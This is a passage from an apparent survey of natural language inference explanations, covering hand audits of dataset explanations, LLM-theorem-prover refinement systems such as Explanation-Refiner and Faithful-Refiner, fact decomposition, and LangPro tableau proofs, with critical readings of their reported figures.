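| Whatever a woman plays is an instrument | yes | no, women also play chess |
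| Violins have four strings | no | yes |
| Every instrument is a violin | no | no |

A proof answers only the question in the middle column. It does catch the reversed explanation in the last row, which BLEU scores highly.

For a contradiction, the prover would have to derive the negation of the hypothesis. For a neutral pair, there is nothing to derive. Researchers who have checked explanations this way, by hand or by machine, have mostly limited themselves to entailment.

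### An audit by hand

Valentino and colleagues translated human explanations into logic themselves in 2021. They took examples from e-SNLI, from WorldTree, and from QASC, a crowdsourced set of science questions in which each explanation combines two facts from a corpus. For e-SNLI they used only entailment pairs. For the other two, they combined the question and its correct answer into a conclusion and treated the explanation as the premises. Two annotators, both researchers in the field, then put each explanation into one of five classes. These are the shares in percent:

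| Class | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, all premises needed | 31.37 | 17.65 | 12.24 | 20.42 |
| Valid, some premises redundant | 31.37 | 7.84 | 26.53 | 21.91 |
| Missing a plausible premise | 17.65 | 21.57 | 38.78 | 26.00 |
| Logical error | 9.80 | 17.65 | 6.12 | 11.19 |
| No discernible argument | 9.80 | 35.29 | 16.33 | 20.47 |
| **All valid** | 62.74 | 25.49 | 38.77 | 42.33 |

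More than half of the explanations were therefore invalid. (The paper's prose gives 62.74% as the invalid share for QASC, but according to its own table that is the valid share for e-SNLI.)

The shares are reported to two decimals, but the samples are too small for that precision. Valentino and colleagues report 100 examples per dataset, which would make every share a whole percentage. The published shares instead fit samples of 51 each for e-SNLI and QASC and 49 for WorldTree. If 32 of 51 e-SNLI explanations were valid, the true share could plausibly be from 49% to 75%. The two annotators both classified 20 examples per dataset and agreed on only about 72% of them.

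e-SNLI's lead is partly an effect of its easy pairs. In half of its valid cases the explanation was redundant. One premise has four people bandaging a head wound, the hypothesis is that people are bandaging an injured head, and the explanation is "People are bandaging an injured head wound". When a premise entails the hypothesis without help, every explanation passes, because adding a sentence can't undo an entailment. "Violins have four strings" would pass too. Anyone who runs this test should therefore first try to prove the hypothesis from the premise alone, and set aside the pairs where that works.

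Even so, 37% of the e-SNLI explanations failed. Camburu and colleagues had earlier rejected about 20% of those for entailment pairs, but they were checking whether the explanations were correct, not whether they were formally valid.

QASC contains an example of a logical error. The question is what group of animals chordates belong to, and the given answer is vertebrates. The explanation is that chordates and vertebrates both have a closed circulatory system. But sharing a property doesn't make one group part of another, since earthworms also have a closed circulatory system and aren't vertebrates. The answer is also wrong, because vertebrates are a kind of chordate, and some chordates, such as sea squirts, have no backbone.

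### Missing premises

The largest class of invalid explanations consists of those that need one more reasonable premise. In a WorldTree question, students are studying bean plants, and changes in the environment affect every trait listed except one. The answer is seed type. The explanation has six sentences:

1. A plant's seed type is an inherited characteristic.
2. Inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones.
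3. An organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics.
4. A plant is an organism.
5. A bean plant is a plant.
6. "Trait" means the same as "characteristic".

The answer doesn't follow from this explanation, though it looks complete, even pedantic. Sentence 3 doesn't rule out that the environment also affects inherited characteristics. Valentino and colleagues charitably read it as "affects only". Even then there is a gap, because the question is about *changes* in the environment and the explanation is about the environment. Closing it requires the further premise that if a change in the environment affects something, so does the environment. They classed the explanation as missing a plausible premise.

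The charitable reading affected how the explanation was classified. "The environment affects acquired characteristics" means that if a characteristic is acquired, the environment affects it. "Affects only" reverses this, so that if the environment affects a characteristic, it is acquired. Valentino and colleagues count reversing an implication as a logical error, so a stricter annotator could have classified the explanation that way.

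They attribute the missing premises to people's habit of taking shared knowledge for granted. Between people this usually isn't a fault, as Tan's examples showed. But an omission is harmless only if the reader supplies the premise the writer had in mind and that premise is true, and neither reader nor writer can check a premise that nobody has stated.

Counting explanations that lack a plausible premise as acceptable changes the results considerably. The acceptable share is then 78% for WorldTree, 47% for QASC and 80% for e-SNLI, so WorldTree nearly matches e-SNLI instead of trailing it by 24 points. Whichever way these explanations are counted, almost a third of all explanations have a worse problem than a missing plausible premise.

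The lenient count depends on annotators' sense of what is plausible, since any argument becomes valid if one adds the premise "If all that is true, then so is the conclusion". A compromise is to let writers omit what they like, then have someone write out the missing premise and check it. Language models have made it easier to write out these premises.

### Explanation-Refiner

*Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* introduced a system called Explanation-Refiner, which combines a language model with Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. It works in a loop:

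1. **Autoformalisation.** The model finds the action verbs, writes each sentence as a formula and converts the formulas into Isabelle code. The explanation's sentences become axioms. The premise and hypothesis become the theorem to prove.
2. **Syntax repair.** Isabelle reports errors such as a missing bracket, or a predicate that the code declares for events but applies to a person. The model corrects them in up to three rounds.
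3. **Proof attempt.** The model drafts an argument in plain English, notes which sentences of the explanation it needs, and turns the draft into formal steps. Isabelle tries to carry out each step. If it succeeds with all of them, the explanation counts as valid.
4. **Feedback.** If a step fails or takes too long, the program finds the first failed step and the sentences it relied on.
5. **Rewriting.** The program drops sentences that the proof doesn't use. The model rewrites the rest in light of the failure, and the loop starts again, up to ten times.

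In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a woman in a wicker chair looking through a photo album, and the hypothesis is "There is a lady with a book".

| Round | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lady is looking through a photo album, which is a type of book. | failed |
| 1 | A woman counts as a lady. A photo album is a type of book. | failed |
| 2 | As in round 1, plus: a woman who is perusing a photo album is with a book. | proved |

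The human explanation failed because it didn't connect the woman in the premise with a lady, or perusing an album with being "with" it. Most readers would miss these gaps. The system made them explicit, but the sentence it added in round 2 states nearly the whole inference.

The formula for that sentence also differs from the English. In the formula, the woman is with the *album*, so the proof still needs the sentence that an album is a type of book. The new English sentence already mentions a book, which makes the sentence about albums superfluous in English.

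The researchers tested the system on 100 explanations from each of the three datasets, choosing them by the same method as Valentino and colleagues. The table compares the results for GPT-4, the best of five models, with the audit by hand:

| Dataset | Valid according to the experts | Proved at first | Proved after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 62.74% | 36% | 84% |
| QASC | 25.49% | 12% | 55% |
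| WorldTree | 38.77% | 2% | 37% |

The first two columns of results both measure how many human explanations are valid, so they should be close. The items may not be identical and the experts read generously, but that hardly explains a drop from 39% to 2% on WorldTree. Many of the explanations that failed at first were probably valid, but the system couldn't translate them or find the proof. The researchers attribute many of the low initial rates to syntax errors. When they had GPT-4 do the translation for a weaker model, Llama 2 70B, and changed nothing else, the share of e-SNLI explanations that Llama refined successfully rose from 7% to 65%.

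Some rewrites closed real gaps, but others only made a sentence easier to translate, so the rise from 36% to 84% doesn't measure how much the explanations improved.

### Faithful-Refiner and later systems

Quan and colleagues built a successor, Faithful-Refiner, with several changes:

- The model parses each sentence's grammar before translating it, to keep track of who did what to whom.
- It checks the formulas for quantifiers that are too broad, as in "all animals are mammals".
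- The prover looks for contradictions by trying to derive "False".
- A tool called Sledgehammer has several automatic provers search for a proof, so success no longer depends on the model's own draft.
- If the search fails, the model lists the explanation's claims and how they are related. Ordinary logic software derives further links from the list. For example, if rain makes the grass wet and wet grass keeps children from playing outside, then rain keeps them from playing outside. The model uses the links to sketch a proof, and the provers attempt each step.

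Quan and colleagues ran both systems with four models. These are the percentages of explanations proved at first and after rewriting for the two strongest:

| Model and system | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Explanation-Refiner | 31 → 71 | 4 → 26 | 2 → 13 |
| GPT-4o, Faithful-Refiner | 39 → 89 | 10 → 79 | 9 → 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Explanation-Refiner | 25 → 69 | 4 → 38 | 3 → 31 |
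| DeepSeek-V3, Faithful-Refiner | 41 → 95 | 17 → 90 | 7 → 73 |

The paper's introduction cites the rises in the last row when it discusses outperforming the older system. The figures that compare the two systems are 69% and 95% on e-SNLI, 38% and 90% on QASC, and 31% and 73% on WorldTree.

Those gains may still be overstated, because Explanation-Refiner did worse in this rerun with GPT-4o than with GPT-4 in its own paper, where it reached 84%, 55% and 37%. Compared with those figures, Faithful-Refiner with GPT-4o gains 5, 24 and 19 points. It also needs fewer calls to the language model. With DeepSeek-V3, it averaged 9.5 calls to refine an e-SNLI explanation, compared with 27.7 for Explanation-Refiner.

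The loop depends heavily on telling the model which step failed. When Quan and colleagues told GPT-4o only that a proof had failed, its final rate on WorldTree fell from 56% to 17%.

Both systems use classical logic, which is a poor fit for some subjects. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, extended Faithful-Refiner so that users can choose the logic. If you are obliged to submit an assignment, you are presumably permitted to submit it. First-order logic, the usual choice, needs an extra axiom for this step. A logic of obligation called KD has it built in:

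$$O\varphi \to P\varphi$$

Here $O$ stands for "it is obligatory that" and $P$ for "it is permitted that". Farjami and colleagues tested four logics on 103 problems, nearly half of them in medical ethics. GPT-4o with KD did best, producing valid explanations for 77.67% of the problems after at most three rewrites. First-order logic led to fewer syntax errors but also fewer proofs, though it worked best for common-sense problems.

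Whether an explanation lacks a premise thus depends partly on the logic, so an audit should name the logic used. A richer logic can also hide assumptions from the reader. The principle that obligation implies permission never appears in the explanation, so a reader who rejects it can't see where the proof uses it.

Another way to improve these systems is to prove less at a time, because one bad formula can ruin the translation of a whole problem. *Prove What You Can* describes Decompose-and-Formalise, a 2026 system that builds an entailment tree, checks it from the leaves upwards and repairs only the steps that fail. The paper's own system also checks each step as a separate small problem, but it discards failed steps instead of repairing them.

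### What a failed proof may mean

In another e-SNLI pair, a bartender dressed all in black is making a drink, and the hypothesis is "A person in black". The original explanation is "A bartender, who is a person, is wearing black". Explanation-Refiner translated it as

$$\exists x\,\exists e\,\big(\text{Bartender}(x) \land \text{Person}(x) \land \text{Black}(x) \land \text{Wearing}(e) \land \text{Agent}(e,x) \land \text{Patient}(e,x)\big)$$

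and the hypothesis as $\exists x\,(\text{Person}(x) \land \text{Black}(x))$. The hypothesis follows at once, because it is just part of the axiom. But the system classed the explanation as invalid. The model's draft tried to show that the particular bartender in the premise is a person, while the axiom says only that some bartender is. Isabelle rejected that step, and this version of the system didn't look for another route.

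The translation is also absurd, since it makes the bartender both the wearer and the thing worn. If the proof had succeeded, it would have done so for a bad reason, because the hypothesis follows from this axiom without the premise.

The next attempt included the sentence "If a person is wearing black, then the person is in black". It also failed, because the translation of the premise used the predicate "Dress" while that of the explanation used "Wearing". The system then changed "wearing" to "dressed", and the proof succeeded. Strictly speaking, the mismatch could be called a logical gap, but fixing it didn't improve the explanation for a human reader.

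*Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026), which uses a similar set-up, found that repeated runs on the same formulas could return "valid", "invalid" or a syntax error, so it takes a majority vote.

For all these reasons, *Prove What You Can* never counts a failed step as evidence against the explanation. Positive evidence of invalidity would be a counterexample, a situation in which the premise and the explanation are true but the hypothesis is false. Isabelle's Nitpick tool searches for such situations. Finding one would at least show that a premise is missing and not just that the proof search failed, though this too would apply only to the formulas.

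### What a passed proof leaves open

**The explanation may be false.** A prover can check that the conclusion follows from the explanation, but not that the explanation is true. Quan and colleagues call an explanation "sound and logically valid" once the prover succeeds, though in logic a sound argument must also have true premises. For *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, people checked the refined explanations from the two best models. None were false in e-SNLI or WorldTree, and 1.82% of GPT-4's were false in QASC (one in 55). An example of a false premise is "all tetrapods have four limbs", since snakes are tetrapods.

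This is reassuring, but the researchers started from human explanations of answers that were mostly correct. The loop cannot detect a wrong answer. The hypothesis that chordates belong to the vertebrates is false, so no set of true statements entails it, and a faithfully translated explanation can pass only if it contains something false. A useful control would be to run the loop on neutral pairs. For the hypothesis "A woman is playing the violin for her friends", the rewriting step could add "Violinists always play for their friends", and the proof would succeed. The share of neutral pairs that pass would indicate how readily the system adds unsupported statements to complete a proof.

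**The explanation may be trivial.** For any premise $p$ and hypothesis $h$ whatsoever,

$$p,\; p \to h \;\models\; h$$

so "If the premise is true, the hypothesis is true" always passes. The people who checked the refined explanations also looked for ones that only repeated or paraphrased the premise and hypothesis. They found none in e-SNLI and somewhat more in WorldTree. The standard must have been lenient, given the sentence about being dressed in black. A stricter one would ask whether the explanation states something that also applies to other pairs. "A violin is an instrument" does, while a rule that mentions every detail of the premise doesn't.

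**The formulas may not mean what the sentences mean.** Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025), in *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, tested this on simple sentences such as "Three boys are jumping in the leaves". They gave GPT-5 five examples and asked for formulas. About 99% of its formulas were well-formed, but only 51.4% were logically equivalent to the reference formula, meaning that a prover could derive each from the other. The usual score, which measures overlap between formulas, makes the result look much better, at 0.803.

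Some of those mismatches are harmless. Another program wrote the reference formulas, and using a different predicate name counts as an error even if the translator uses it consistently. Other mismatches change which conclusions can be proved. For example, a smaller model left out "excitedly" when translating "There is no dog excitedly playing with water in the grass". Dropping a detail normally weakens a claim, but after "no" it strengthens it, so the formula denies that any dog is playing with water in the grass. A prover would then accept conclusions that the sentence doesn't support.

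Counting successful proofs does not reveal such mistakes. Quan and colleagues removed the quantifier check from Faithful-Refiner and had people look for errors in samples of the formulas. With DeepSeek-V3, 35% of the QASC samples had a quantifier error, compared with 15% for a version that kept this check but had no syntax repair. Wrongly broad axioms make more conclusions provable, and removing the check raised the share of QASC explanations proved from 90% to 93%.

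They also tried to measure automatically how faithful the translations were, by turning the formulas back into English and computing their similarity to the original sentences. On e-SNLI, Faithful-Refiner averaged 0.79 and Explanation-Refiner 0.67. But a similarity metric can give a high score to a formula that loses part of the meaning. For "The boy is inside of the building", a formula that left the building out of the event scored 0.81, above both averages.

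In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) study how a proof can be accepted even when its formulas misstate the source text. Their system adds model judges that compare the formulas with the text, checking, for example, whether each formula means the same as its sentence and whether any claim is missing. On e-SNLI, Isabelle accepted 99.7% of the final outputs, but only 63.3% were both accepted by Isabelle and rated faithful to the source by a separate model judge.

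That judge agreed with people only 70.2% of the time. It rejected 16.4% of the correct translations and accepted 39.2% of the wrong ones. Correcting for these rates lowers the 63.3% to about 54%. In a smaller set checked by hand, 52% of the final outputs were correct, so roughly half of what the prover accepted was probably a mistranslation.

Imperfect judges are still useful. When Xu and colleagues removed the judge that compares single sentences with their formulas, the share of outputs that passed all remaining checks but were wrong rose from 10.7% to 28.0%.

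Rewriting can also change the text in ways that introduce errors. In the set that people checked, it raised the share of correct e-SNLI translations from 44% to 52%, correcting the translations of 16% of the problems but breaking those of 8%. In one case, the system added the premise that somebody was human, which the source didn't state, and the judge accepted it because it was plausible.

Explanation-Refiner and Faithful-Refiner rewrite the explanation as well as its translation. A figure such as 95% therefore describes explanations that a language model has rewritten until they passed, and doesn't measure the quality of the originals. The share proved before any rewriting is the relevant measure of the originals. It is 41% in the same experiment, which is probably too low because some translations failed. Anyone who publishes refined explanations should include the originals, so that readers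 can see which premises the system added and judge whether they are true.

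## Formats that aim to be both natural and checkable

Free text is natural but hard to score, and logical proofs are exact but depend on translations that are often wrong. Abzianidze argued in 2023 that explanation datasets face a similar trade-off. A fixed structure makes automatic scoring possible, but generating the structures with a program, as for RuleTaker, produces artificial sentences and inferences, and writing them by hand, as for EntailmentBank, is slow.

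The table summarises how he compares the formats.

| Format | Sentences and inferences | Labels explained | Detail | Automatic scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text (e-SNLI, chain of thought) | natural | all three | rich | unreliable |
| Highlights and relations between phrases | natural | all three | too little to explain the label | reliable |
| Proofs from facts and rules (RuleTaker) | artificial | entailment, contradiction | doesn't show how a rule applies | reliable |
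| Entailment trees (EntailmentBank) | more natural than RuleTaker's | entailment | doesn't explain single steps | too strict about paraphrases |
| Semantic tableau proofs | from existing NLI datasets | entailment, contradiction | down to single words and rules | reliable in principle |

The last row is Abzianidze's own proposal, and the comparison favours it. The comparison leaves out how easily readers understand each format and whether untrained people can write it, and free text would do best on both. The last row also describes a plan, while researchers have used the other formats for years and found their faults.

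### Relations between words and phrases

In one of Abzianidze's examples, the premise is that "the drugs that slow down or halt Alzheimer's disease" work best when people take them early. The hypothesis is "Alzheimer's disease is treated using drugs". A highlight would mark "slow down", "halt" and "treated". A slightly richer format also names the relations between them:

- "slow down" entails "treat"
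- "halt" entails "treat"

A program can score such a list with the $F_1$ formula used for entailment trees. If a model gives only the first relation, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}} \approx 0.67$$

This score is generous. The premise joins its two claims about the drugs with "or", so the inference needs both relations. With "and", either relation would be enough, but the list would look the same. The list therefore gives the knowledge behind the inference without the reasoning. Abzianidze adds that a language model may already have this knowledge, so producing the list isn't evidence that it reasoned soundly.

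A relation may itself need explaining, and *XTE* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2020) builds such explanations from dictionary definitions. In one example, the premise is that Iran is a signatory to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the hypothesis is that the convention is an agreement. The system starts from "signatory" and moves from definition to definition, prioritizing words close in meaning to "agreement". It finds that a signatory signs a document and is bound by it, that a document records ownership or an obligation, and that an obligation is a kind of agreement.

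Anyone can read this chain and look up each link, but it isn't a proof, because a record of an obligation isn't an obligation, and a document that records ownership needn't be an agreement. Silva and colleagues don't present the chain as a proof.

The system treats any such path as a sign of entailment unless a separate check finds a conflict. It needs that check for pairs like "A woman is taking off eyeshadow" and "A woman is putting make-up on". Eyeshadow is make-up, so there is probably a path, but the sentences describe opposite actions.

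### Splitting sentences into facts

Another approach is to split the hypothesis into small facts and label each one, which shows which part of the hypothesis decides the label. Huang (2026), in *Atomic-SNLI*, did this for SNLI. In one pair, the premise is about men in a courtyard, some reading books and others talking. The hypothesis, "Men are throwing books and talking outside in a courtyard", contains three facts:

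| Fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Men are throwing books. | contradiction |
| Men are talking outside. | entailment |
| Men are in a courtyard. | entailment |

The label for the whole pair follows the same rules that underlie e-SNLI's grading. A pair is an entailment if the premise entails every fact in the hypothesis, a contradiction if it conflicts with at least one, and neutral otherwise. Unlike proofs and trees, this format can therefore explain neutral pairs, by identifying the facts that the premise neither entails nor contradicts. If the premise is that swimmers jump into a pool, and the hypothesis adds that they do so during a swim meet, that fact is the swim meet.

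Most SNLI hypotheses are too short to benefit from being split into separate facts. Of the 9,824 in the test set, 89.2% contain a single fact. "A woman is playing an instrument" would probably stay whole, and labelling it "entailment" doesn't explain that a violin is an instrument.

Splitting can also lose information. One of Huang's examples turns "A girl is swinging rather high" into separate facts, including "The girl is rather high". In other cases the facts conflict with the premise only when taken together. For example, the premise might be that exactly one of two women is playing the violin, and the hypothesis that both are. The premise leaves open which woman is playing, so the rules give "neutral", but the correct label is contradiction. Huang acknowledges that the rules assume the facts are independent.

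The rules also did badly in an experiment. The published percentages imply that the test set has 29 entailed hypotheses with three facts. A small model that judged each fact separately recognised only 6 of them under the strict rules, because one misjudged fact is enough to lose the entailment. It recognised 20 when it judged each hypothesis as a whole.

Huang's remedy was to add up the model's probabilities for each label over all the facts and choose the label with the highest total. This raised the 6 to 13, but the label no longer has to follow from the facts. In the courtyard example, a model that was certain and correct about all three facts would give entailment a total of 2 and contradiction a total of 1, so it would wrongly predict entailment.

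The Atomic-SNLI dataset has about 625,000 training facts, which Huang labelled automatically with the help of existing models. Training on these facts instead of SNLI raised the accuracy of three small models by 7 to 10 percentage points on three-fact hypotheses and by 0.5 to 1.7 points on two-fact ones. The larger gains are based on only 149 hypotheses. More importantly, the test set has labels only for whole hypotheses, so the results don't show whether the models' labels for individual facts, which are the explanation, are correct.

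Popovič and Färber (2025), in *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, split the premise instead. Their model, JEDI, marks passages in the premise that each state a fact and judges the hypothesis against each of them. In one example, the premise gives the history of the Ottawa Sun newspaper, and the hypothesis is that Toronto Sun Publishing acquired it in the late nineties. The explanation for the label "contradiction" is the passage that dates the acquisition to 1988. Because JEDI only quotes the premise, it can't invent facts, whereas a language model that rewrites the premise might.

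They compared units of different sizes on ANLI, a benchmark written to fool strong models, and on HANS, which tests whether a model relies on superficial sentence patterns.

| What the model points to | ANLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary classifier) | 68.1% | 79.1% |
| Whole sentences | 67.9% | 83.1% |
| Facts | 65.6% | 76.9% |
| Single words | 65.8% | 33.0% |

Models that pointed to words did about as well on ANLI as those that pointed to facts, but performed very poorly on HANS, where guessing between the two labels would be right about half the time. Models that pointed to whole sentences did better than those that pointed to facts on both tests. Popovič and Färber conclude that sentences are a good choice when finer detail isn't essential. But most SNLI premises are a single sentence, and pointing to that sentence would explain nothing.

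The JEDI paper calls the system's predictions faithful because each entailment or contradiction can be traced to a passage. But JEDI first classifies the whole pair, and the passages can only confirm that label or change it to neutral. Without this first step, its ANLI accuracy fell to 59.7%. A cue word could determine the first label, and the passage might then only confirm it. Neutral predictions come with no passage.

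### Linking propositions

Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, split both sentences and leave the final label to a solver. Their system works in three steps:

1. A parser and a fixed set of rules turn each sentence into a formula made up of short propositions, such as "dog runs".
2. For each hypothesis proposition without an exact match in the premise, a small neural network either links it to one premise proposition or leaves it unlinked. A link means that the premise proposition entails or contradicts the other.
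3. The solver combines the formulas with the links and derives the label.

Suppose the premise is "dog runs" ($r$) and "cat sleeps" ($s$), and the hypothesis is "dog moves" ($m$). If the network links $r$ to $m$ as an entailment, the solver can derive the hypothesis:

$$(r \land s) \land (r \to m) \models m$$

If the link were a contradiction, $r \to \neg m$, the label would be contradiction, and without a link, the label would be neutral. A reader can therefore see which link the label depends on.

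Nobody had labelled links for training, so Feng and Bikakis used the sentence labels. For each training pair, the program took the links the network predicted and tried every change to a single link. The solver computed the label for each version, and the program trained the network to predict links that led to the correct label.

| Test set | Whole sentences, no links | Trained links | Links from a network trained on sentences |
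|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.2% | 78.2% | 51.1% |
| MNLI (matched) | 79.1% | 61.4% | 39.4% |
| MNLI (mismatched) | 80.3% | 62.0% | 39.1% |
| SICK | 87.1% | 84.2% | 72.8% |

Training the links helped a lot, but classifying whole sentences was still more accurate on every test set. The gap was about 18 points on MNLI, whose sentences are more varied. Every network in the table had only 33 million parameters, so a larger one might do better in any column.

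The links are less reliable than the label accuracy suggests. Feng and Bikakis tested the trained networks on pairs of propositions with known relations. On pairs from SNLI and MNLI, the networks recognised 97–99% of the entailments but only 29–45% of the neutral pairs, so they often found a relation where there was none. A wrong link can still lead to the right label, so label accuracy doesn't measure whether the links are correct.

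A language model also annotated 2,000 errors, and one of the researchers reviewed the annotations. In 66% of the errors, the formulas had lost or distorted part of the meaning. In 63%, the network had chosen an unacceptable link, and 40% had both problems. In 11%, some of which overlap with these, a hypothesis proposition needed support from several premise propositions at once, which this kind of link can't express.

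### Proof by looking for a counterexample

Abzianidze's proposal uses the semantic tableau, a proof method from the 1950s that tries to build a counterexample. To prove an entailment, one assumes that the premise is true and the hypothesis is false, and works out what else would have to be true. If every possibility ends in a conflict, there is no counterexample and the entailment holds. To prove a contradiction, one assumes that both sentences are true and again checks whether every possibility ends in a conflict.

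A tableau looks like an upside-down tree. *LangPro* (2017), which describes a tableau-based prover, explains a branch as a situation in which everything written along it holds. In an entailment tree, by contrast, the lower sentences entail the ones above them.

Take the premise "many birds hover high" and the hypothesis "few birds fly". A counterexample to the contradiction would be a situation where both are true. Either everything that hovers high flies, or something hovers high without flying, so the search splits into two branches:

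```
1. TRUE:  many birds hover high
2. TRUE:  few birds fly
│
├─ Left: something hovers high but doesn't fly. Call it c.
│     3. TRUE:  c hovers high
│     4. FALSE: c flies
│     5. TRUE:  c hovers               (from 3)
│     Conflict between 4 and 5: whatever hovers flies
│
└─ Right: everything that hovers high flies.
      6. TRUE:  many birds fly         (from 1)
      Conflict between 2 and 6: many is not few
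```

The left branch closes because hovering is a kind of flying. In the right branch, the birds that hover high are all flying, so many birds fly, which contradicts line 2. Both branches close, so the sentences can't be true together.

The Alzheimer's example works similarly. If the premise is true and the hypothesis false, there is a drug that slows down or halts the disease, but the disease isn't treated using that drug. The word "or" creates two branches, and each of the two relations closes one of them. The tableau therefore shows that the inference needs both relations, which the list of relations didn't show.

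LangPro works in a natural logic rather than the formulas that Explanation-Refiner uses. The notation keeps a sentence's words and their grouping, so each line of the proof can be written in ordinary words. LangPro still needs a parser to find the grouping, and the parser can get it wrong.

### Four tasks from one proof

Abzianidze proposes running LangPro on existing NLI datasets and deriving four tasks from its proofs, each requiring a more detailed explanation than the one before. For the pair about birds, a model would have to produce the following:

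| Task | Required explanation |
|---|---|
| Word relations | "hover" entails "fly"; "many" excludes "few" |
| Word relations and rules | the same, plus the rule that splits the search for "many" and the rule that reduces "hovers high" to "hovers" |
| Unlabelled proof | the word relations and the tree, without the names of the rules |
| Complete proof | the tree with all its rules and relations |

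The second task is needed because some inferences don't depend on any relation between words. For example, "Not all birds fly" entails "Some bird does not fly", but the list of word relations for this pair is empty. The rules explain the inference, with two for the negations, one for "all" and one for "some".

He recommends an F-score for the first two tasks. Proofs are also easier to compare than entailment trees, because every word in them comes from the sentence pair. A program can identify each word by its position in the original sentence, so a model does not need to paraphrase.

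However, the same pair can have several correct tableaux. In Abzianidze's proof for the Alzheimer's pair, the conclusion that the disease isn't treated using the drug appears twice, once in each branch. It depends only on lines above the split, so one could derive it once before splitting and get a smaller tree that is just as correct but doesn't match the original. A scorer would need a list of all the correct proofs, as for RuleTaker, or a program that checks whether each step in the model's tree follows the rules. The second option seems better, since LangPro already has the rules.

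### Can LangPro supply the proofs?

Abzianidze's position paper reports no results for models on the four tasks. The evidence for the proposal comes from LangPro's performance on SICK, a dataset of about 10,000 simple sentence pairs. According to *Learning as Abduction* (Abzianidze, 2020), LangPro found proofs for about two thirds of the entailments and contradictions (67.9% recall), and its proofs rarely disagreed with the dataset's labels (94.3% precision). The reported accuracy of 84.4% is less informative, because LangPro answers "neutral" whenever it finds no proof, and more than half of SICK's pairs are neutral.

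High precision matters most for a collection of reference explanations, because low recall only makes the collection smaller. Existing datasets contain more than a million pairs, so Abzianidze considered at least 20,000 proofs realistic, over ten times the number of trees in EntailmentBank. But 20,000 is at most 2% of those pairs, and they would be the ones that are easy for a prover. He expects the proofs to be varied enough, because LangPro has up to 80 rules for different constructions. Where the prover's label differs from the crowd workers' label, experts would choose the label.

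Precision also measures only whether the label is right. To reach these figures, LangPro learned additional word relations from SICK's training pairs. When it couldn't prove a pair labelled entailment or contradiction, the program looked for a relation that would close the remaining branches. For example, a pair in which looking toward the stars entails looking toward the sky taught it that "star" entails "sky". Abzianidze graded 312 relations learned in this way:

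| Learned relation | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct | 26.6% |
| Reversed | 28.9% |
| Wrong | 28.8% |
| Dependent on context | 15.7% |

A proof that uses "star entails sky" gets the right label for a false reason, and in the first of the four tasks that false relation would be part of the reference explanation. A proof collection should therefore use the version of LangPro without learned relations, which had higher precision (97.6%) and only about six points lower recall. This version takes its word relations from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary database, but it can still pick the wrong sense of a word. In another analysis of the prover, Abzianidze found that wrong senses and wrong dataset labels caused most of its rare false proofs, while missing knowledge caused most of its failures to find a proof.

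*Neurosymbolic AI for Natural Language Inference in French* (Skandalis, Abzianidze and colleagues, 2025) adapts LangPro to the French version of SICK. The adapted system's precision was 96.8%, but its accuracy was only 71.1%, partly because it had no French source of word relations.

Abzianidze lists several kinds of inference that the proposal doesn't cover, including comparatives and counting. This would rule out e-SNLI explanations such as "Three is not two", although Skandalis and colleagues list another prover that handles arithmetic. The method also excludes inferences that are only likely. For example, inferring that a man leaning over a truck is touching it would require that "lean over" entails "touch", which is not always true.

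Neutral pairs are left for future work too. A tableau seems well suited to them, because a branch that stays open describes a counterexample. For "A woman is playing the violin for her friends", the open branch would describe a situation where the woman plays and no friends are present. But a branch can also stay open because the prover lacks a fact. If LangPro lacked the fact that violins are instruments, the open branch for the original violin pair would describe a world where they aren't, and LangPro would label the pair neutral on that basis. Someone would have to check that each open branch describes a real possibility.

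The 2023 paper ends by saying that work on a "proof bank" has started, but the bank doesn't seem to have appeared. The 2025 paper on French, which Abzianidze co-wrote, lists existing NLI datasets, including some for logical reasoning, but doesn't mention it. The publication list on Utrecht University's page *Dr. Lasha Abzianidze PhD* doesn't mention it either, though this is weak evidence because the list also omits the 2023 paper. For now, the tableau format is a detailed plan that one can't use to evaluate a model.

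### The case for free text

Camburu and colleagues considered formal language when they designed e-SNLI, but gave three reasons for preferring free text. People deciding whether to trust a model can read it, and annotators can write it without learning a notation. Explanations might also eventually be collected from existing writing, where people already give reasons in ordinary sentences.

The first reason still counts against tableaux. Abzianidze calls these proofs "user-friendly", but his paper doesn't test this with readers. Most people would surely prefer "Hovering is flying, so many birds are flying, not few" to the tree above, and that sentence contains both word relations the proof needs.

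Free text is also much cheaper to collect than entailment trees. LangPro's proofs would be cheap as well, but only for pairs it can prove. People can write free text for any pair, including neutral ones, and it can explain why a label is likely rather than certain. In one neutral e-SNLI pair, a woman stands behind a laughing child in a swing, and the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The worker wrote "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother".

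Free text remains hard to score, and Abzianidze concludes that accurate automatic scoring requires abandoning it. That may be right for a benchmark that has to run without human judges, but not for an explanation that people will read.

One format can sometimes serve both aims. The worker's sentence about the child and the woman contains two relations between words, which a program could score. The experiments with rewritten hypotheses showed that extracting such relations from finished sentences is unreliable. But e-SNLI's workers highlighted words before they wrote, so a future project could also ask its workers to connect the highlighted words and choose a relation from a short list. The relations would be easy to score and the sentence easy to read, though a person would still have to check that the sentence uses the relations correctly.
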